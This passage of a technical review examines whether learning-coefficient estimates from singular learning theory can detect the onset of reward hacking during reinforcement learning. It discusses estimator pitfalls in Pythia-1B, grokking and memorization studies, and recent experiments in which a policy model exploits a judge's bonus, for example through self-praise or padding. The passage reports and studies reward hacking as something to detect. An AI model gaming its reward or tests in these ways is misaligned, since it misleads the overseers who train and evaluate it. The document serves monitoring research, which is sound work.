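A formula for quadratic losses shows how this can happen. It appears in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. If the loss curves upwards in some direction with curvature μ, that direction adds

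½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. Take nβ = 1,000. A direction with curvature 1 adds almost exactly 1/2 when γ is 1, but only 1/4 when γ is 1,000 and about 0.005 when γ is 100,000. A much flatter direction, with curvature 0.001, already adds only 1/4 when γ is 1. The estimate is in effect a count of the directions that are steep enough to compete with the localization term, and γ decides how steep that is.

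This would matter little if a network's directions were either clearly steep or completely flat, because the count would then be the same over a wide range of γ. Ji and colleagues looked for such a range in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, and found none. Each tenfold increase in the ratio of nβ to γ multiplied the count by about four, and by more at the largest ratios, so no setting stands out as giving the true count.

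The example in the last section used δλ = 100 in the formula for the critical sample size, which put the switch at about 19,800 data points. If different sampler settings had given a gap of 1,000, the formula would have put it at about 248,000. So we can't use estimated gaps in λ to predict when a switch will happen unless we first show that the estimates are on the right scale.

Cullen and colleagues deal with the problem by holding the sampler's settings fixed and not relying on absolute values. Their theory gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2 for a certain trained network of width K that adds numbers modulo p, which is about 80,900 for K = 1,024 and p = 53. They found that the estimates grow in proportion to K and p, but did not test whether the estimates reach the predicted values.

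### A slope can produce a negative coefficient

λ cannot be negative, because the volume of good parameters cannot grow as the tolerance shrinks. The estimate can be, if the checkpoint is not at a minimum.

Cai works through the simplest case, a loss that is a straight slope with no curvature at all. Let g be its gradient and let h = 1/√γ be the localization radius, which is roughly how far each parameter can move. The samples then form a bell curve centred not on the checkpoint but at a distance th²‖g‖ downhill from it. Their average loss is lower than the checkpoint's by th²‖g‖². The estimator multiplies this by t and returns

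−t²h²‖g‖².

With t = 1,000 and h = 0.01, the result is −1 when ‖g‖ = 0.1 and −100 when ‖g‖ = 1. Both numbers reflect the steepness of the slope and the sampler's settings, so they don't measure how simple the solution is.

A negative estimate is recognizably wrong. The error is more dangerous at a checkpoint with both curvature and slope, because the estimate can stay positive and look plausible. Suppose that curvature contributes 300 to the estimate at each of two checkpoints, and that the slope subtracts 1 at the first and 100 at the second. The estimate falls from 299 to 200, which looks like a move to a simpler solution. Keeping the sampler's settings fixed doesn't prevent this, because the gradient itself has changed.

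### Using the variance instead

Cai's remedy builds on an estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019. It uses the spread of the sampled losses instead of their average:

λ̂ = t² × variance of the sampled losses.

For the loss u², this also gives 1/2. The formula doesn't include the checkpoint's own loss, so there is no baseline to choose and subtract. That choice can greatly change the average-based estimate. In one of Cai's experiments, the estimate after one epoch, or pass through the training data, was −3,161 with the checkpoint's loss as the baseline, 235 with the lowest loss along the sampled path, and 4,322 with the lowest loss sampled around the final checkpoint.

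When researchers measure each loss on a small batch, the variance comes from differences between batches as well as from movement of the parameters, and the factor t² amplifies both. In a test with the loss u² at t = 10,000, Cai added a little artificial noise to the measurements. The uncorrected estimate was 6.8, of which 6.25 came from the noise.

To correct for this, Cai measures the loss several times at the same parameter setting, using different batches. These measurements can differ only because of the batches, so their variance gives the amount to subtract. In the u² test, the corrected estimate was 0.58. The expected value was 0.55, slightly above 1/2 because the steps had a finite size.

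Cai then trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, for 100 epochs each. In every run, the corrected estimate fell by 86% to 88%, reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28% to 39% by epoch 100. Changes in the noise hid this rise in the uncorrected variance, which fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs. The noise correction was 55.1% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40, and 59.2% at epoch 100.

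A curve can therefore have the wrong direction as well as the wrong scale, even when all runs agree. But the corrected curve doesn't measure λ cleanly either. A slope adds t²h²‖g‖² to the variance, which is the same size as its effect on the average-based estimate but has the opposite sign. The reversal appeared in 19 of 20 combinations of run and localization radius, but disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss fluctuations. Cai presents the result as a diagnostic that depends on the chosen radius, not as a measurement of λ.

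### Standard settings in a billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues asked how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B and whether the model still works afterward. The model's task was to predict the closing bracket in nested strings such as ( [ ] ). They defined a safe region in which the model's predictions stay almost the same. Among other limits, accuracy could change by at most two percentage points.

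They ran the sampler with the standard settings of a widely used library, including γ = 100, on four checkpoints and six parts of the model, one of them the whole network. After 160 steps, the median displacement was about 3 times the typical size of a weight at the smaller step size and 7 times at the larger one. No chains ended in the safe region. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at every setting, and the medians at the smaller step size were −172 and −544 for the two inverse temperatures.

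These estimates are negative for the same reason as estimates taken on a slope. Pythia-1B learned from general text, so even its final checkpoint is not a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, and the sampler's gradient steps trained the model on the test strings. At the smaller step size and lower inverse temperature, the full model's loss fell from 1.38 to 0.81 while its weights moved far from their original values.

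Tighter localization does not solve the problem. Keeping the typical displacement to 5% of a weight's size would require a γ of about 700,000. The localization term would then be so strong that the loss gradient would have almost no influence, and the samples would be random noise around the checkpoint. Their average loss would still reflect the curvature there, but the sampler would no longer explore the low-loss region that the theory describes.

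The researchers had also run a larger set of estimates with a much weaker loss gradient, covering every component at all 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers released. In that set, sampling at the final checkpoint raised the full network's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 the network would get by guessing evenly among its 50,304 possible tokens.

When sampling destroys the model, the estimates change over training in a misleading way. If the sampled loss is always about 10, then λ̂ is roughly nβ × (10 − current loss), which rises whenever the current loss falls. Across all checkpoints, the full-model estimates had a correlation of about −0.99 with the ordinary loss, though the correlation was weaker after the first 2,000 training steps, when the loss changed less. According to the last section, a switch to a more complex exploit should lower regret and raise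 λ, but a sampler that destroys the network would produce the same pattern for any improvement. Researchers should always check for this correlation, which is easy to do.

### How much of the estimate is ordinary curvature?

Ji and colleagues then replaced the SGLD chains with small random displacements that stayed almost entirely in the safe region. They also replaced the loss, which measured how well the shifted model predicts brackets, with how far its predictions had moved from the checkpoint's. The checkpoint is always an exact minimum of that quantity, so there is no slope to distort the result.

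In the safe region, curvature, as measured by the Fisher information, accounted for almost all of the estimate. With displacements of about 2.5% of a typical weight, the Fisher approximation matched the average change to within 0.04%. Higher-order effects, such as directions along which the loss rises as u⁴, made up about 0.03% of the estimate at a typical large inverse temperature.

Singular learning theory is valuable partly because it handles directions that curvature describes badly. Those directions hardly affected the estimated learning coefficient when weight perturbations were small enough to preserve Pythia-1B's behavior. At that scale, a researcher could compute the curvature directly and get nearly the same estimate without the difficulties of SGLD. The study covers one model and one synthetic task, so the result may not hold for others.

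One result appears to contradict it. After Cullen and colleagues' networks had learned to generalize, λ̂ kept falling while the total curvature of the loss began to rise. But curvature alone could produce this pattern, because λ̂ is closer to a count of steep directions than to a sum of their steepness. If a few directions become much steeper while many others flatten out, the sum rises and the count falls.

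### Comparison with a known circuit

The estimates would be easier to trust if they picked out the parts of a network that perform a given task. To test this, Ji and colleagues first identified the parts of Pythia-1B that complete brackets, without using any geometry. The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately. By switching components off and editing their outputs, they found 26 that form a five-stage circuit. The evidence for the circuit is strong. When they removed the signal that tracks open brackets, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random signals of the same size left it almost unchanged.

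At the final checkpoint, switching off a component tended to have a larger effect if its estimate was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The estimates also depended on how the researchers scaled the random displacements, although the theoretical λ does not. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when every weight received a displacement of the same absolute size instead of one proportional to its typical magnitude.

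The evidence is weaker for changes over time, which monitoring depends on. Changes in a component's total Fisher information from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. Replacing each component's importance with the median importance of all components only lowered the correlation to 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model rather than from anything specific to the component.

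The count of steep directions was more specific, with a correlation of 0.40 for a component's own changes and 0.13 for the general trend. But for the components of the bracket circuit, the correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew in importance by acting more strongly along directions that the data had already constrained, so the number of constrained directions could stay the same.

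The same could happen with an exploit. A model that already knows how to edit a file and make a test pass may need to learn little more to cheat. If reinforcement learning mainly makes an existing ability more likely to appear, the hack rate could rise sharply with little change in the estimated learning coefficient. The bracket experiment shows that a component's influence can grow without a matching change in this kind of estimate, but it does not show that this happens in reward hacking.

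Estimates from the SGLD runs that left the safe region did track one feature of the model's development. As training progressed, the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket became easier to read from the model's internal state. The estimates had an overall correlation of 0.46 with that progress, after adjustment for loss, weight size and training step, but the correlation was 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. They reflected the long trend but not the timing of individual changes, and we need that timing to detect an onset.

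### What reinforcement learning makes harder

All the tests above use a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the policy produces its own data, so the data change as the policy does. If researchers sample fresh trajectories at every checkpoint, λ̂ can change because the network has changed or because the trajectories have. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes part of this problem. Using the same stored trajectories removes more of it, but requires the importance weights that Elliott and colleagues use.

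Those weights can become extreme. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens and a small parameter change makes each of them 1% more likely. The answer's weight is then 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If each token becomes 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.007. A few trajectories can therefore dominate the average. If 999 trajectories have weight 1 and one has weight 1,000, the standard formula for effective sample size gives about 4. This gets worse as an SGLD chain moves away from the checkpoint, because the sampled policies become less like the ones that produced the data.

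Sampling fresh trajectories avoids the weights but reintroduces the noise. If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rate estimated from 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.016. When nβ is 1,000, an error of that size in the checkpoint's baseline shifts λ̂ by about 16. That might be tolerable if the switch changes λ by 100, but not if it changes λ by 10. The variance-based estimator does not need the baseline, but it requires repeated measurements at each sampled setting, each with newly generated answers.

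The slope distorts the estimate most when the model is halfway between honest work and the exploit, and the distortion disappears once the exploit takes over. In the earlier one-parameter model, where the policy picks an exploit worth Δ more reward with probability p, the gradient is Δp(1 − p). With Δ = 0.4 and p = 50%, the gradient is 0.1, and at t = 1,000 and h = 0.01 the slope contributes −1 to the estimate. At p = 1% it contributes only about −0.002. A graph of λ̂ would therefore show a false dip centred on the switch, while the variance-based estimator would show a false peak there.

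Such a dip could even be useful as an alarm, because it would coincide with the switch. But it would take a lot of computation to measure the gradient this way, and training already computes the gradient at every step. The dip would also appear during any rapid improvement and would not be evidence of a Bayesian phase transition.

Ji and colleagues measured changes from the checkpoint's own predictions. This avoids the slope and works for any policy, but the reward then plays no role in the measurement. The result describes how tightly the parameters constrain the current behaviour. It is not the coefficient of the regret in Elliott and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem's predictions about competing solutions would not apply without a further argument.

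### Comparisons at fixed settings

The rankings of estimates are more reliable than their absolute values. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the preconditioned sampler put pairs of networks in the right order more often than plain SGLD over a wider range of step sizes. In Pythia-1B, leaving out the early SGLD steps nearly doubled the typical estimate but hardly changed the ranking of components, with a median correlation of 0.994. With the more careful sampling method, doubling or halving the radius or the inverse temperature also left the ranking almost unchanged.

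Most of this evidence compares components at one checkpoint, or networks at known minima. Comparing checkpoints before and after a switch is harder because the slope, the noise and the type of minimum can all change along with λ. Researchers should choose the sampler's settings before the run, keep them the same at every checkpoint, and repeat the analysis at several localization strengths γ. If the estimate rises across the switch at one γ but falls at another, they have not established whether λ rose or fell.

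Researchers should publish the average sampled loss as well as λ̂. If it is below the checkpoint's loss, either the checkpoint was not at a minimum or the sampler has trained the model further. If it is close to the loss from random guessing, the sampler has changed the weights so much that the model no longer works. The distance the weights moved is a further check on this. Chains should settle by the end of the burn-in and differ from each other by less than the change the researchers want to report.

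At each checkpoint, the slope contributes roughly t²h²‖g‖², where g is the gradient. A change in λ̂ no larger than this could be entirely due to the slope. Comparing λ̂ with the curvature measured on the same samples shows whether λ̂ adds anything to that simpler calculation. If a change passes both checks, we can reasonably say that the local geometry changed between the two checkpoints and in which direction, but the measured size of the change still depends on the sampler.

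## Do learning-coefficient estimates track stages of learning in supervised networks?

Researchers have tested whether changes in λ̂ coincide with learning by training small supervised networks and comparing each network's λ̂ curve with other evidence of what the network was doing.

### A network whose solutions are visible

The toy network of Chen and colleagues has 18 parameters and represents six features as arrows in a plane. The arrows show which solution the network has reached, and the researchers also calculated the loss at each known type of solution. They could therefore recognise a stage from the arrows and the height of the loss plateau, without using λ̂.

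They trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near a high-loss, four-armed solution so that it would pass through several others. They also ran training 400 times from starting points drawn from the posterior for a dataset of 100 examples. In both experiments the loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the calculated levels, while λ̂ rose in steps, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

In one of these steps, training can move from the pentagon solution, which leaves out one feature and always outputs 0 for it, to a version that always outputs 1/12, the feature's average value. The loss drops from 0.0687 to 0.0618, but the missing feature's arrow and bias, which could vary freely before, now need exact values. That fixes three parameters and raises the theoretical λ from 7 to 8.5.

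The estimates were rough. λ̂ was negative at the most degenerate solutions, although it still ranked the solutions correctly. This is still the best-controlled evidence that λ̂ tracks stages of training, because the researchers identified the stages independently and knew the true λ for some of them.

### Stages drawn from the curve itself

Nobody knows a larger network's solutions in advance, so Hoogland and colleagues started from the λ̂ curve. They smoothed it, differentiated it with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and placed a stage boundary wherever the derivative was close to zero. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched each stage.

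They applied this to a language model with two attention layers. By about step 900, its predictions approximately matched how often one token follows another in ordinary text. Between then and step 6,500, it learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use the position of each token. From then until step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences by predicting B after "A B … A". The circuit needs two groups of attention heads. The first group to develop looks at the previous token, and the second uses the first group's output to find what followed the current token when it appeared earlier. The model's ability to learn from its context improved as the second group formed. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage.

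They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression. The model is given example inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and has to predict the next output. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict roughly zero, which is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples. λ̂ fell over the next two stages, up to step 320,000. The model still improved on typical inputs in these stages, but it became worse at using examples when the inputs were unusually large.

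In those later stages, many weights in the model's final normalization layer went to zero, so the model's output no longer depended on many of its other parameters. The researchers conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ̂. The language model's λ̂ also fell temporarily, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming. A fall in λ̂ can therefore accompany either a new ability or a loss of robustness that does not show up on the training data.

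In each model, four of the five stages matched independent measurements. That match is the evidence that λ̂ tracks learning; the existence of stages is not, because λ̂ was used to set their boundaries. Training runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, standard curvature statistics did not show the same clear boundaries.

But a model changes in many ways during training, so a researcher who checks enough measurements will probably find one that changed in any given interval. A stricter test would place the same number of boundaries at random and count how many of the same measurements changed there. The boundaries also miss one change. The heads that later formed the induction circuit started to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed it.

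A single λ̂ for the whole network could easily miss a change in one small part. George Wang and colleagues addressed this with a refined coefficient for individual attention heads. The sampler varies only the weights of the head being measured. Hoogland and colleagues describe the approach as measuring the coefficient for parts of a network and on different kinds of data. To study reward hacking, researchers could measure λ̂ separately on prompts that contain a loophole. However, the per-component estimates in Pythia-1B, described in the last section, were poor at showing when individual parts of the bracket circuit changed.

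### From a general method to memorized answers

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learns a general method and later replaces it with memorized answers. This is the closest supervised parallel to a switch from an intended solution to an exploit.

Each of their training sequences contains 16 pairs of an input x, which is a list of eight numbers, and an output y. Each y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a little noise. The eight weights make up a hidden task. The model has to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The tasks come from a fixed list of M tasks, and the researchers varied M.

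Ridge regression and a memorizing method both do well here. Ridge regression estimates the task using only the pairs seen so far, so it can handle any task. The memorizing method weights each of the M training tasks by how well it fits those pairs and predicts with the weighted average. It has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, although its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows, and it does worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

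In this comparison, the training loss corresponds to the proxy reward and the loss on new tasks to the true reward. The analogy is imperfect because there is nothing wrong with the training loss, and the observer chooses to prefer the general method. The network also doesn't need to discover memorization by chance, as a policy must discover an exploit.

The researchers trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each number of tasks M, from 1 to 32,768. In another run, every sequence had a new task. With very few tasks, the network went straight to memorizing them. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards the level of ridge regression, then rose as the network began to memorize. With 362 or more tasks, the network settled on ridge regression. The runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between memorization and ridge regression.

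To check this without assuming the two methods in advance, the researchers collected every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and looked for the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second most important direction matched the difference between memorizing and ridge regression. This kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random motion, so the researchers trusted the turn in the checkpoints' path only because it coincided with the turn in the loss on new tasks.

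The free energy formula can explain the detour. If ridge regression is simpler but slightly less accurate than memorization, the posterior should favour ridge regression first and memorization later, just as it should favour a more complex but higher-scoring exploit later. Adding tasks shrinks the accuracy gap and should make memorization more complex, and both effects delay the switch. Consistent with this, the network moved away from ridge regression at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and step 14,700 with 128.

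Those step counts are an imperfect measure of how much the network had learned, because the learning rate rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps. It was about 5% of its maximum at the earlier switch and 29% at the later one. The main results also come from one random seed, with every run starting from the same parameters.

Carroll and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating λ for the finished networks. With few tasks, the memorizing networks had a lower λ̂ than the ridge regression networks. Their λ̂ rose with M and overtook that of the ridge regression networks at around the values of M where detours began, as the explanation requires. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers found surprising. They suggest that the finished networks may have memorized the tasks incompletely. The sampler had also not fully settled when run on the final checkpoints from runs with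 few tasks, and this comparison uses those checkpoints, among others, to represent memorization.

A monitor would need to detect the change within a single run. The researchers also estimated λ̂ throughout training, with less consistent results. For some of the smaller values of M that produced a detour, λ̂ spiked at about the step where the network turned towards memorization. For larger values the spike was weaker or absent, although the network still switched methods. In those runs the switch came close to, or during, a fall in λ̂ that occurred in all the runs. The researchers suspect that a collapse of internal weights, like the one in the earlier regression model, caused the fall and hid the effect of the switch.

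The run with unlimited tasks is a control because it has no list to memorize. In the runs without a clear spike, λ̂ still looked elevated compared with this control. This supports running a control with the loophole closed when looking for an exploit, since the comparison can reveal a difference that isn't visible in a single curve. But the elevation had no sharp beginning, so it could not have shown when the switch happened.

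The theory also predicts that the posterior should eventually favour memorization, which has a lower loss for any finite number of tasks M. The networks trained on 362 or more tasks never switched to memorization. Perhaps they were too small to memorize so many tasks, or lost the ability to reorganize as training went on. Carroll and colleagues also consider that more training might have produced the switch, and that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian learning, but they reached no firm conclusion.

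### Does the estimate change before grokking?

In grokking, a network moves in the opposite direction, from memorizing answers to using a general method. Cullen and colleagues tracked λ̂ during this change in two-layer networks that learned to add numbers modulo 53, and averaged the curves over 100 random seeds.

λ̂ rose after the networks had memorized the training examples, peaked before accuracy on new examples jumped, and fell as the networks generalized. It kept falling for some time after accuracy had levelled off. So the peak came before grokking, the main decline accompanied it, and a further decline followed.

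The early peak is encouraging because the researchers report that λ̂ closely followed the loss on unseen examples, even though it was estimated only from training data. Similarly, a useful monitor for reward hacking would have to track the true reward without measuring it.

There are several reasons not to treat the peak as a working alarm. An observer can recognise a peak only after λ̂ has started to fall, which shortens the warning. Someone monitoring training would have only one noisy run, not an average of 100 runs. The total curvature of the loss, a simpler quantity, also peaked before generalization. The two measures diverged only after grokking was over, so the study doesn't show that λ̂ gives an earlier warning than curvature.

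Grokking is also an awkward example of a Bayesian phase transition because, as with a simpler exploit that only ties with honest work, the leading terms of the free energy give no critical sample size. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off doesn't cover transitions to lower complexity, although lower-order terms in the formula might. Cullen and colleagues avoid the problem by using λ only to identify which solution the posterior prefers and attributing the timing to training dynamics.

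Attempts to use free energy to predict the timing of changes during training have had little success. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* reports a weak fit, but each run had only 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, which limited how precisely Lakkapragada could date each change.

The meaning of a change in λ̂ is also uncertain for these networks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares networks that grokked with networks that learned steadily and finds no relationship between λ̂ and how far researchers could compress a network. One might expect a network that needs fewer effective parameters to compress better, so the result is a reason to be careful about calling every drop in λ̂ a simplification. It doesn't contradict the theory, since a compression method can miss the kind of simplicity that λ measures.

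### Sharp totals and gradual parts

A sudden change in λ̂ may not come from a sudden change inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and the model's overall performance changed sharply although no single head did.

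A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose ten heads each push the model towards the right token, and each push grows steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps. If s is the sum of the pushes and the model chooses that token with probability 1/(1 + e^(5 − s)), the probability rises from 0.7% to 99.3%. About three-quarters of that rise happens in the middle 400 steps, while each head's push grows only from 0.3 to 0.7.

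Since λ̂ is one number for the whole network, a jump in it could also combine many gradual changes. Hoogland and colleagues partly accept this. They expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them, and they look for the pauses instead of jumps. That answers the objection but weakens the prediction, because a gradual rise between two pauses is harder to distinguish from ordinary learning than a sudden jump.

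Conversely, the survey describes a model of learning in which individual abilities appear abruptly but at different times, so the total loss declines smoothly. Hoogland and colleagues likewise expect only large-scale changes to appear as separate stages in the λ̂ curve. An exploit that works on a small share of prompts could therefore begin suddenly but barely affect the estimate for the whole network.

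A recent claim of a phase transition in a larger language model is based on measures other than λ̂. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examines 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. It treats the changes in the model's internal state from layer to layer as a flow, which it classifies as either drifting or working. Two measures of this flow jumped together between training steps 256 and 512, which the paper interprets as a phase transition.

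Pythia's developers released no checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken five steps or 250. A third measure, of how quickly the flow contracts, became positive after the change but did not jump. At step 0, the untrained model's deep-layer states also counted as working, although the flow was only passing through that phase and was still drifting by another measure. The same event can therefore look abrupt or gradual depending on the measure, and one measure alone can suggest a phase that the model has not entered. Both problems also apply to λ̂. In Pythia-1B, the SGLD estimates for the full model mostly followed the loss, so they are not independent evidence of stages in models of this size.

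### Plateaus without a posterior

An older theory, called saddle-to-saddle dynamics, explains plateaus and sudden drops in loss without a Bayesian phase transition. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent slows near a saddle, eventually moves away in a direction that lowers the loss, and may then approach another saddle with a lower loss. Researchers understand these dynamics best in deep linear networks.

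The simplest version has two weights, a and b, whose product should reach a target s. The loss is ½(s − ab)², and both weights start equal and small. Under continuous gradient descent, the product u = ab grows at the rate 2u(s − u). It grows slowly at first because u is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s.

Now suppose the data contain two patterns of this kind, a strong one with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1, and both products start at 0.001. The network has learned 90% of the strong pattern by time 1.7, but doesn't reach 10% of the weak one until about time 2.4. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them, even though the example contains no noise, posterior or competition over complexity.

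λ normally rises in this account as well. For a linear network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs that passes everything through a layer of r units, theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2 if the network uses them all. That is 99.5 for one unit and 198 for two. Lakkapragada's estimates for such networks, in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory*, followed a similar curve but were somewhat lower. A network that picks up one pattern after another should therefore show a falling loss and a rising λ̂ whichever theory is right. The opposing staircases of Chen and colleagues fit both.

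Researchers who use singular learning theory mostly treat the two accounts as compatible. Chen and colleagues point out that work on linear networks usually chooses its measure of complexity to suit the data, whereas λ is defined the same way for every model. They suggest that the free energy formula could explain the observation that networks become more complex only when necessary. Another argument is that flat directions can influence a training path even if training is not Bayesian. Carroll and colleagues expect that some still unknown principle of this kind governs training and depends mainly on loss and λ.

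These replies do not prove the connection. Even *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which builds on singular learning theory, says that the observations from gradient training "remain empirical results".

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived a different signature of a transition and tested it in a linear network. They considered how changing the weight of one training example affects the model's loss on another. Suppose the posterior gives probability π to an old solution and 1 − π to a new one. Switching between the solutions then adds a term to the covariance of the two losses, equal to

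π(1 − π) × (change in the first example's loss) × (change in the second's).

The term is largest when π is one half, where it is about 25 times larger than when π is 99%. It is also largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so it could help identify what changed as well as when.

Their network learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The influence of one example on another peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction, and sometimes changed sign. Training on "dog" at first helped with "sparrow", because both are animals, and later made it harder to learn that a sparrow is a bird. Removing an example for a short period of training had the largest effect at the predicted peak of its influence.

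This is stronger evidence than a matching curve, because the researchers intervened in training and the result agreed with the prediction. But it doesn't settle which account is right, because they got a similar result from a calculation that, like saddle-to-saddle theory, tracks how strongly the linear network has learned each pattern. A further obstacle in a large model is that the term appears only if the sampler visits both solutions, and localization can keep the sampler near the one the checkpoint has already reached.

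The two accounts are harder to separate because λ̂ does not always rise. Neither explains its long declines in the regression model, since saddle-to-saddle dynamics describes networks that become more complex, and the usual Bayesian transition is from a simple solution to a more accurate and complex one. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem. The lack of an explanation matters for reward hacking because a switch to a simpler exploit would lower λ too.

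## Does reward hacking begin abruptly or gradually?

The right experiment depends on how long the onset of reward hacking lasts. Checkpoints saved every hundred steps would miss a ten-step onset, while a five-hundred-step onset would leave time for many careful LLC estimates. The view that hacking begins abruptly comes largely from Pan and colleagues, who reported "phase transitions" in 2022.

### Thresholds in model size

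The nine flawed rewards came from four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Within each environment, network sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The four sudden falls in true reward occurred with three of the four traffic proxies and one of the two COVID proxies.

In the COVID case, the proxy omitted political cost, which the true reward included. Larger networks tightened social distancing earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This policy scored better on the proxy but raised the political cost, because it imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of infection.

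All four thresholds lie along model size. In the published abstract, Pan and colleagues define phase transitions as "capability thresholds" and list the capabilities as model capacity, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations, without including training time. They varied training time in one experiment, on a Riverraid proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly. The true reward at first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued, but they marked no phase transition. When they varied network size, the Riverraid proxies caused no fall in true reward, so a threshold in size is a poor guide to what happens during training.

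### Smooth curves and a sharp turn

Later in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same kind of decline and found a smooth curve. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgments, and then optimized language models against the imitations. To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the KL divergence, which grows as its outputs become less like those of the starting policy. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning followed

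R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy.

True reward peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the derivative is zero. At twice that distance, the policy still has 61% of its peak gain in true reward, and it loses the whole gain only at about 2.7 times d*. In these runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. By this formula, a run whose true reward peaked at step 1,000 would still have 61% of the gain at step 2,000.

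Gao and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, and they note that it probably fails near d = 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues did not find a threshold in policy size either. Their policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

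*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. On that definition, the onset is the peak of the curve of true reward against proxy reward, where the slope passes through zero without an abrupt change. But the curve averages over many prompts and probably over many small errors in the reward model, so it could be smooth even if the policy starts exploiting each error suddenly.

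*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how a steady process can also change direction abruptly. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every reward is a linear function on it. A policy that follows the steepest increase in proxy reward travels in a straight line until it meets a face, and must then move along it. If true reward falls in the new direction, the decline starts at that turn.

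In a simplified example, training adjusts the share of tasks a model attempts, x, and the share of its answers that it pads, y. The true reward is x − y/2 and the proxy is x + y/2. Starting from x = y = 0, steepest ascent on the proxy raises x twice as fast as y, and the true reward reaches 0.75 when the model attempts every task. After that, only more padding can raise the proxy, and the true reward falls to 0.5. The true reward switches abruptly from rising to falling without any jump in its value. Because the proxy has a single maximum and no barrier on the way to it, this sharp turn does not require two competing solutions. However, the example describes the space of policies, and a network's parameter space could have barriers that the policy space lacks.

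One set of experiments in small artificial environments varied how strongly each policy optimized the proxy, rather than following policies over training time. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of these experiments.

These three papers still shape the discussion, but unlike experiments from the past year, they don't track how often a language model uses a particular exploit from one training step to the next.

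### Onsets in recent training runs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL, in which one language model judges another's answers. The proxy reward is the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers record the score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus.

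They count an onset only when the average gap between the proxy and the ordinary score passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut passes another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the full range because exploitation emerges gradually. Six of their eight settings produced hacking in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

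| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Width as share of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions, polite tone | 68 | 68–79 | 16% |
| Health questions, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4% |
| Instruction following, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 40% |
| Instruction following, set format | 301 | 301–443 | 47% |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 1% |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 3% |

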